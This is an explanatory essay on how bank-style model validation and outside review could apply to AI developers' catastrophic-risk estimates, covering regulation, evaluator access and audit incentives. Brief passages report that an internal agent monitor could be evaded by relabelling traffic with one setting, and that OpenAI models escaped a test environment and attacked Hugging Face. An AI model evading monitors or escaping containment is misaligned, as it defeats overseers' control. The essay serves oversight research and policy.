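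The agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year. They thought validation was especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and recent data contain little stress, as was the case in 2006.

Sometimes a bank can't carry out part of a validation, for instance because it has no data on outcomes. The agencies asked banks in this position to pay even more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior managers fully, and compensate by adjusting the result, restricting the model's use or relying on other methods as well. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can never be fully validated either, so this may be the most useful passage in the letter for anyone who has to judge one.

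Banks were also supposed to keep an inventory of the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. Including retired models let a validator check whether each replacement gave a lower risk figure. Similarly, if an AI developer commissioned five risk estimates and published only the lowest, a validator could find this out from an inventory that listed all five.

### Effective challenge

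The letter's guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Weakness in one of these three conditions can make the other two ineffective. Suppose a risk model contains a serious error. The reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing it, a 50% chance of pressing the point if they notice, and a 50% chance of getting the model changed if they press. The chance that the bank corrects the error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. A reviewer who noticed every error would raise that only to 25%, while giving the original reviewer enough reason to press the point 90% of the time would raise it to 36%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an organisation that responds to a failed model by hiring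 better mathematicians may be strengthening the condition that was already strongest.

The 2011 letter said that validators should generally be staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the checking, since they know the model best, but an independent party had to review their work and add its own checks. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, the 2011 guidance also covered in detail reporting lines, pay and the explicit authority to challenge developers. Pay matters because a reviewer whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits also has an incentive to approve the desk's models.

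An independent reviewer may still have no reason to object to a model. If they gain nothing from approving it but also gain nothing from fighting a powerful colleague, the easiest choice is to approve it.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, or OCC Bulletin 2026-13) replaced it. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and the term "effective challenge" but changes much else.

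| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those that rest on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Harm considered | Adverse consequences of decisions | Adverse financial consequences |
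| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | People with technical knowledge; rigour matters more than structure |
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Models in the inventory | In use, in development or recently retired | In use or in development |
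| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the 2011 guidance had no asset threshold. The old $1 billion threshold that Orrick cites came from the FDIC, which added it when it adopted the guidance in 2017.

Of the changes, the one on independence matters most when the problem is motive. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They have a point, since JPMorgan's separate model reviewers still passed its faulty VaR model. But an outsider can check whether a reviewer reports to the head of trading far more easily than measure how rigorous the review was. A bank that wants a weak review will therefore find a rule about rigour easier to satisfy on paper than a rule about structure.

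The agencies no longer list incentives as a condition for effective challenge. In a passage on roles and responsibilities, they do mention conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models.

The new guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example when there is "an urgent business need". The bank should then inform the people involved of the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. A business often feels the need most urgently when a lower risk figure would be most profitable, though some emergencies are real. For example, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was over its VaR limit when it pressed for its new model.

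A bank that ignores the guidance faces no supervisory criticism for doing so. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner may therefore have to wait until bad validation endangers the bank, even though correcting the model earlier would have been cheaper.

### Why the agencies changed it, and who objected

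The agencies attributed the revision to their experience as supervisors, feedback from the industry, and advances in modelling. The Federal Reserve told its supervisors that it wanted an approach tailored to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. According to Orrick, banks had spent heavily on validation cycles and documentation. Orrick also said that industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggested people were applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, particularly at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year.

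A small bank that validates a simple loan-scoring tool every year may well be wasting money, but the agencies could have fixed that just by raising the asset threshold. That waste does not explain why they also loosened the text on independence for the largest banks.

The exclusion of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, attracted more attention. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 rules suited conventional statistical models and fitted large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed the rules without replacing them. Banks increasingly link AI agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and an error can then spread through a whole process without anyone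 being clearly responsible for it.

The same piece argues that labeling a text "guidance" may not settle how much force it has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label. Examiners may therefore keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its AI systems, even though the new guidance gives the bank no standard for answering them.

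By June, bank examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, went further. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, state attorneys general were pressing Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objects more broadly to recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks, and warns that these policies could obstruct oversight as AI risks grow, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

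In April the agencies also promised to ask the public for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC filled part of the gap on its own. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI, following an executive order.) The OCC (2026) suggests classifying an AI system more by what could go wrong and how much authority it has than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The most consequential uses may call for more independent validation.

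That is a sensible way to rank risks, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. A bank may also adapt the independence of the checks to the case.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have moved in the opposite direction. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage from models that perform poorly. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The definition of a model includes methods that produce qualitative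 results, so a bank must validate a model that rates a risk as "low" as well as one that estimates it at 0.3%. The same principles apply to AI models.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Under it, each institution rates the risk of its models and reviews the riskier ones more closely.

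Both countries therefore kept AI inside their general rules, while the United States excluded generative and agentic AI from its own. A language model is hard to validate with tools designed for a credit score, as the American agencies say, but all three parts of validation still make sense for it, even if the tests are different. A bank can also adapt a broad principle more easily than start from nothing. It is too early to tell which approach leads to fewer failures.

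### Do such rules work?

There is little direct evidence on whether SR 11-7 made banks' models more accurate. It applied to all the large US banks at once, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. The JPMorgan case shows that a badly flawed model could still pass a bank's validation process within a year of the guidance, but one case can't show how many other bad models validators stopped.

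Economists have better evidence on a related question, whether banks with stronger risk functions take less extreme risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied about seventy of the largest US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It scored each bank's risk function every year, mostly on what the 2011 guidance calls influence. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

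The measure of each bank's extreme risk was its expected shortfall, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in the year, or roughly the worst dozen days. Banks that had scored higher before the crisis had lower extreme risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower extreme risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

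Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and fall by 4% on their worst days, while the other half fall by 6%. Four-fifths of the cautious banks and one-fifth of the others have strong risk functions. Suppose also that these risk functions have no effect on the falls. Banks with strong risk functions will still fall by 4.4% on average, compared with 5.6% for the rest. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the risk officers.

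Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in caution between banks. It doesn't remove the effect of changes in a bank's caution, such as when a new chief executive both promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets. There may also be a bias that makes risk officers look less useful than they are, because banks that plan to take more risk have more need of a strong risk officer. The study moderately supports the idea that standing matters. It doesn't test model validation, and its data end before SR 11-7 began.

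The British bank HBOS is an example of risk staff challenging management without the standing to change its decisions. Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the bank's directors that it was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. By Moore's account, his successor was a sales manager who had never worked in risk management. HBOS denied dismissing him for his warnings, and KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated on its behalf and found in its favour. HBOS needed a government rescue in 2008. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority the day after Moore's evidence became public.

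Listening to Moore might not have saved HBOS, because he dealt largely with how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, and its heaviest losses came from corporate loans. The record of the group risk directors, who held a more senior post, is better evidence. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that they lacked experience in risk management, had low status compared with the heads of the business divisions, and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. HBOS thus fell short on competence, influence and incentives, but it would have met a rule that required only a risk department.

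### What a validator would ask about an AI risk estimate

Bank validation assumes that a model can be somewhat wrong without disaster, because the bank holds capital against losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine how far the same discipline carries over to AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, though they write for themselves. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm reaches:

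expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a certain mistake in a year, and the mistake would cost each of 5,000 customers $20,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A bank could absorb that. But Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI risk has no equivalent of capital, since no reserve can undo irreversible harm. They prove that only prevention works against such harm, but the proof assumes that review can't catch an irreversible action in time, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also show that a hundred agents built on one AI model share its faults, so approving them one at a time misses the risk that they all fail together.

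Without a buffer, an undetected error in the estimate does more damage, so the validator has more reason to be strict. Applying the three parts of validation to an estimate of the harm from an AI model leads to questions like these.

Conceptual soundness:

- Which scenarios did the assessors leave out, and could any of them add enough harm to change the decision?
- Where two choices were defensible, what would the estimate have been with the other one?
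- Did the experts know which safeguards and earlier steps to take as given, and does the calculation treat them the same way?

Ongoing monitoring:

- Does the estimate describe the AI model that people will actually use, with the same tools and safeguards?
- What have attackers, defenders and newer AI models done since the assessors chose their inputs?
- What figures did earlier or abandoned versions of the estimate give, and who decided to drop them?

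Outcomes analysis:

- Which of the risk model's predictions should have come true by now, and did they?
- How accurate were the same experts on questions that have since been settled?
- Which inputs has no trial or incident ever tested, and do the people deciding on the release know that?

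## Who can challenge an AI developer's risk estimate

A bank's supervisor can demand answers to questions like these, but outsiders who ask an AI developer mostly depend on its willingness to reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by people from 28 organisations, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. American bank supervisors decided in 2011 that a reviewer needs incentive, competence and influence, and nobody who might review an AI risk estimate yet has all three.

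### Reviewers inside the company

The people who know most about a new AI model work for the company that built it. An internal risk team can test the model long before release, read its training records and question the engineers who designed the safeguards. But the team answers to managers who want to release the model, and its members often own shares in the company.

Those managers also decide how much influence the team has. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject recommended safeguards. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee responsible for safety. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a person in such a post may have reasons to play down awkward findings, or too little authority to make the company act on costly ones. Still, an internal judgement can sometimes stop a model, as when OpenAI dropped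 a planned release over safety concerns.

Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, has proposed that AI developers have internal auditors. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies a standard corporate governance scheme to these companies. The teams that build and run the models manage the risks day to day, and a separate risk team advises and challenges them. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors, not management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that such auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

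An internal auditor who doesn't know whether the $168 million estimate in the invented example is right could still find out how many earlier estimates the team produced, who chose the experts, and whether anyone answered the reviewers' objections. If the team had discarded a $256 million estimate a week before the decision, the auditor, whom the head of the risk team could not dismiss, would tell the board.

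Schuett's internal audit proposal would mainly give people who challenge a risk estimate more influence. Auditors are usually better at checking procedures than at judging whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, and the company still pays them. Directors also have a duty to shareholders, who gain from a release. Schuett calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be sufficient, and there is no direct evidence yet of how well it works at an AI developer.

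### The terms on which outsiders get in

Developers promise outside evaluation but leave themselves room to skip it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, recommends such assessments "where appropriate", and the companies' own policies have similar qualifications:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
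| Policy on outside evaluation | "as appropriate" | "when available and feasible" | "as appropriate" |
| Who picks the evaluators | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays them | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; OpenAI offers testers payment | The company pays its outside testers |
| Power to delay a release | None in its policy | None in its policy | None in its policy |

Most outside evaluators test a model through an external interface shortly before release. This can show what the model can do, but a risk estimate also depends on the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its own use of the model. The software and tools around an AI agent can also change its test performance, so OpenAI argues that a useful evaluation report specifies the claim the test was designed to check.

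Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders examine the risk argument itself. Its February 2026 policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances. Anthropic said its models did not yet require it, but invited METR to review the part of the first report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

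METR (2026) published its own assessment in May, along with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected in Anthropic's report. This is close to what bank supervisors call effective challenge, since competent outsiders read the argument, publicly disagreed with parts of it and expected the text to change. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 three months earlier, so the review came too late to delay the release.

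At OpenAI, the terms have varied. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than planned, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to address gaps in earlier drafts. They published a detailed account, but Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation.

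Google DeepMind did more of the work itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company's own experts rated the severity of what outside testers had found and wrote the reports. Testers in that position have no say in how serious the company considers the problems they find.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI accepted stronger terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. They answered a detailed questionnaire about their models, monitoring and internal use of AI. METR sent them a draft a week in advance as notice, but could publish without their approval. Yet METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the result. It let companies leave the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

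An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on AI companies for access. METR turns down even donations from the companies' employees, but twelve of the fifteen evaluations listed in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator that angered OpenAI could still test its products after release, but it might lose the early access that makes a warning useful.

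### Reviewers who work in the developer's offices

Evaluators can learn much more with the access an employee has. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could relabel its traffic by changing a single setting and avoid monitoring altogether. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

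This kind of finding can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a developer assumes its monitor stops 95% of an internal agent's harmful actions, so 5% get through. If 20% of the traffic bypasses the monitor, 24% get through (all of that 20%, plus 5% of the remaining 80%). The estimated harm should then be almost five times as high, even if every test of the monitor itself was accurate.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such reviewers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised them ongoing access. Amodei's proposal would let the company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other parties' secrets, but not findings that merely make it look bad. Charnock and colleagues want the reviewers to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

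A reviewer who spends years in a developer's offices may start to see things as its employees do, or hope for a job there. Charnock et al. suggest rotating reviewers, making them wait before they can join the developer, and having their colleagues outside the company check their findings.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the developer. The signatories also want each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. Disclosing disagreements would help readers of a risk estimate most, because a single agreed report can hide a tenfold difference between its authors' estimates.

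### What companies do with outside findings

Publishing a finding is of little use if the developer ignores it. A team led by Stephen Casper looked for public evidence of responses in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The researchers collected evaluation reports on leading AI models by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and narrowed down the findings:

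| | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in them | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a hazard by developers' own published standards | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these 179, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |

A response counted as adequate only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and publicly attributed it to the finding. By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) got no adequate response. Casper and his co-authors found government policy responses to 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one involved binding action.

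Companies may have fixed many problems without announcing it. During METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the company took less than a day to fix a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored, and the public knows this only because METR reported it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study is therefore only weak evidence that companies ignored the findings, though it strongly supports the claim that outsiders can't tell what happened to most of them. This is a serious problem for anyone judging a risk estimate, because they can't assume that a known weakness has been fixed.

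Requiring companies to respond to an outside reviewer's findings would address this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did about each problem and why. The reviewer would then retest the system and check whether the repairs caused new faults. The company and a public oversight body would receive the full report, and businesses that use the AI model would receive only the findings relevant to them.

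### Who picks and pays the reviewer

Before 2008, credit rating agencies were supposed to judge mortgage securities independently, but the banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating.

John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that the share of a CDO that a leading agency rated AAA was, on average, about 12 percentage points larger than the share that qualified for AAA under the agency's main model. On a $1 billion CDO, this turned about $120 million of riskier debt into AAA securities, which banks could sell at a higher price.

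The agency's adjustments to its model's results tended to be largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. The agency could have had good reasons to depart from its model, but if analysts were adding useful information that the model lacked, their adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate.

Those results establish a bias but don't isolate its cause. A change in who paid for bond ratings gives a better test. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers, its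 ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, which suggests that the fees influenced the ratings.

The best evidence that different rules can correct this comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year but let each factory choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

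The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so skill alone does not explain the difference.

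Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the heaviest polluters making most of the reduction. If emissions follow a bell curve, a fall of that size moves a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The effect on pollution was smaller than the effect on honest reporting, as one would expect, because an accurate report reduces pollution only if the factory fears what the regulator will do with it. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

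The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Simple arithmetic suggests why rechecking matters. If an auditor gains G from a false report, and a recheck exposes it with probability q and costs the auditor L, honesty pays when:

q × L > G

Suppose an honest report would cost an AI evaluator a $2 million contract, and there is a one-in-five chance that a recheck would expose a dishonest report. Exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $10 million to deter dishonesty, and without rechecks no penalty would be large enough.

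A similar system for AI would have developers pay into a common pool, and an independent body would assign evaluators and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The second team could check benchmark scores, tests of safeguards and records of expert interviews, but not the probability of a catastrophe in the way an engineer can remeasure smoke from a chimney. Assigning evaluators at random would also be less useful because there are only a handful of leading developers and few organisations qualified to assess them. The common pool and repeat tests should transfer better to AI because they don't depend on having many developers or evaluators.

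In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body to test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, charges them fees and is supervised by the SEC. Such a body could prevent a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but if the developers controlled its budget and board, they could make it lenient towards all of them.

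### Government institutes

Government testers don't gain financially from a release, and some of them are highly skilled. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before release. It has also attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

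AISI's weak point is its influence. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access has been under threat. Because it relies on goodwill, it has some of METR's reasons to be polite. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also prefer not to quarrel with them.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The last of these matters most for risk estimates. If AISI put the expected damage from a model at $500 million and the developer put it at $50 million, British law would not require anyone to resolve the difference.

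The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no legal powers to access models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no definition of acceptable risk. It also noted that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so British law would have limited reach.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that AISI should be independent but not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Companies may well be more open with scientists than with an authority that can fine them. However, Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to require access and let AISI do the testing. Companies would still know that the results could be used against them, but the testers would no longer have to please them to get access.

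### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better incentive than almost any other reviewer to estimate the risk accurately. It can also raise its price, demand safeguards or refuse cover. Carpenter and colleagues rely on this discipline when they propose that underwriters estimate the losses from imagined AI catastrophes.

An insurer's financial incentive to study a developer's risks covers losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million. One risk has a 2% annual chance of causing a $100 million loss, and another has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year for the first and $500,000 for the second, so it has four times as much reason to study the first, even though the second has 500 times the expected cost to the public.

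Insurers also have little data on AI losses for setting prices, and they can decline to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers therefore seem more promising as a check on estimates of frequent, moderate harms, such as errors by AI agents that handle payments, than on estimates of the disasters that matter most in a release decision.

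### What the law requires

Laws in the United States mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved. A developer can comply without hiring an outside evaluator, as long as it discloses that. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who report grave dangers.

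New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law after amendments. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee the developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further, and as Charnock and colleagues quote it, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law independently. That audit is valuable, but an auditor could confirm that a developer had published and followed its framework without deciding whether its risk estimate was any good.

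*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while giving the government some means to verify it. The main gap it finds for outside challenge is in verification. It concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluators and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

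The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of the risk itself. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Other laws could copy this rule, which is sensible because it makes developers treat an unreviewed estimate as less certain.

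Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act lets the European Commission obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, whether or not the developer invites them. METR already has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also give developers less control over who reviews them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously.

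An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, welcomes the move from disclosure to verification, arguing that state laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Its author helped to develop the idea of licensed verifiers and so has reason to favour it, but the criticism of the state laws is fair. Under the proposal, a government centre and other officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and verifiers would risk losing their licences if they were lenient. Whether that is enough depends on who chooses the verifier. If developers could replace it at will, it would be in much the same position as the rating agencies.

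### Secrecy, security, delay and the shortage of reviewers

An outsider who sees how a developer trains its models could leak methods worth billions of dollars, by accident or on purpose. Evaluators can reduce this danger. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Reviewers can also work in the developer's offices on its laptops, so that the developer can log what they do and prevent them from taking copies away.

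Some of the reluctance has more to do with legal risk, because board minutes and incident reports that a company shares with a reviewer could end up in court. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle legal demands for these documents. That may ease the legal concern, but outsiders have good reason to examine a company that fears what its records would reveal.

The security objection is harder to dismiss because a detailed public account of a hole in a developer's monitoring could help someone exploit it, and an account of how an AI model might assist a biological attack could help someone carry one out. The usual answer is to give the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publish a redacted version. Readers must then trust someone else to judge whether the redactions were necessary. It helps if the reviewer, rather than the developer, reports whether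 the redacted material would change the conclusion.

Other dangerous or sensitive industries accept permanent outside inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and the OCC keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These examples show that companies can protect valuable secrets with government inspectors in the building. They offer little evidence about whether inspectors could keep up with AI models, which change much faster than nuclear plants.

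A company has good reason to resist a review that delays a launch by weeks, because the delay costs it money. Suppose a two-week review costs a developer $100 million in profit and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of harm. The review prevents $500 million of expected harm, five times what it costs. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the harm, the review saves the developer an expected $25 million, so the developer will refuse the review unless someone requires it. Reviewers can shorten the delay by testing partly trained models while training continues, and by staying at the company so they don't have to relearn its systems for each review.

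The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff. If METR placed four of them at each of five companies, it would have fewer than ten left for everything else, and rotating the placed staff would be almost impossible. METR and Redwood also had too few people for the investigation at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

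Experts in this field also change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* lists 18 people as authors or advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Charnock and colleagues think a ban on everyone with ties to a developer would exclude too many people who understand the subject, and they prefer disclosure and case-by-case limits.

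A small team of evaluators could repeat only some of a developer's tests. If the team chose which ones without warning, the developer would have a reason to do all of them carefully, as auditors in Gujarat did when their work was rechecked. Some of the work needs statisticians or insurance underwriters more than AI researchers. A competent actuary who can't train an AI model could still spot a discarded estimate, a missing scenario or a set of experts who all lean the same way.

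## How to tie the estimate to the release decision

A good reviewer achieves little if the developer can release the model anyway, or can replace a criticised estimate with a lower one. Bank regulators had the same difficulty after 2008. They let banks keep their risk models but added other calculations, so that a low figure from a bank's own model would reduce its capital requirement by less.

### Calculations that a bank finds harder to shade

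In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second figure, stressed VaR, using market data from a twelve-month period of severe stress, and to hold capital against both figures. The $100 million portfolio used earlier had a requirement of $22.1 million, based on a calm year with a daily standard deviation of 1%. If the standard deviation in the stressed year is 3%, stressed VaR adds $66.3 million, bringing the total to $88.4 million. A quiet year therefore no longer produces a low requirement. But the stressed year must come from the past, and the next crisis may be worse or of a different kind.

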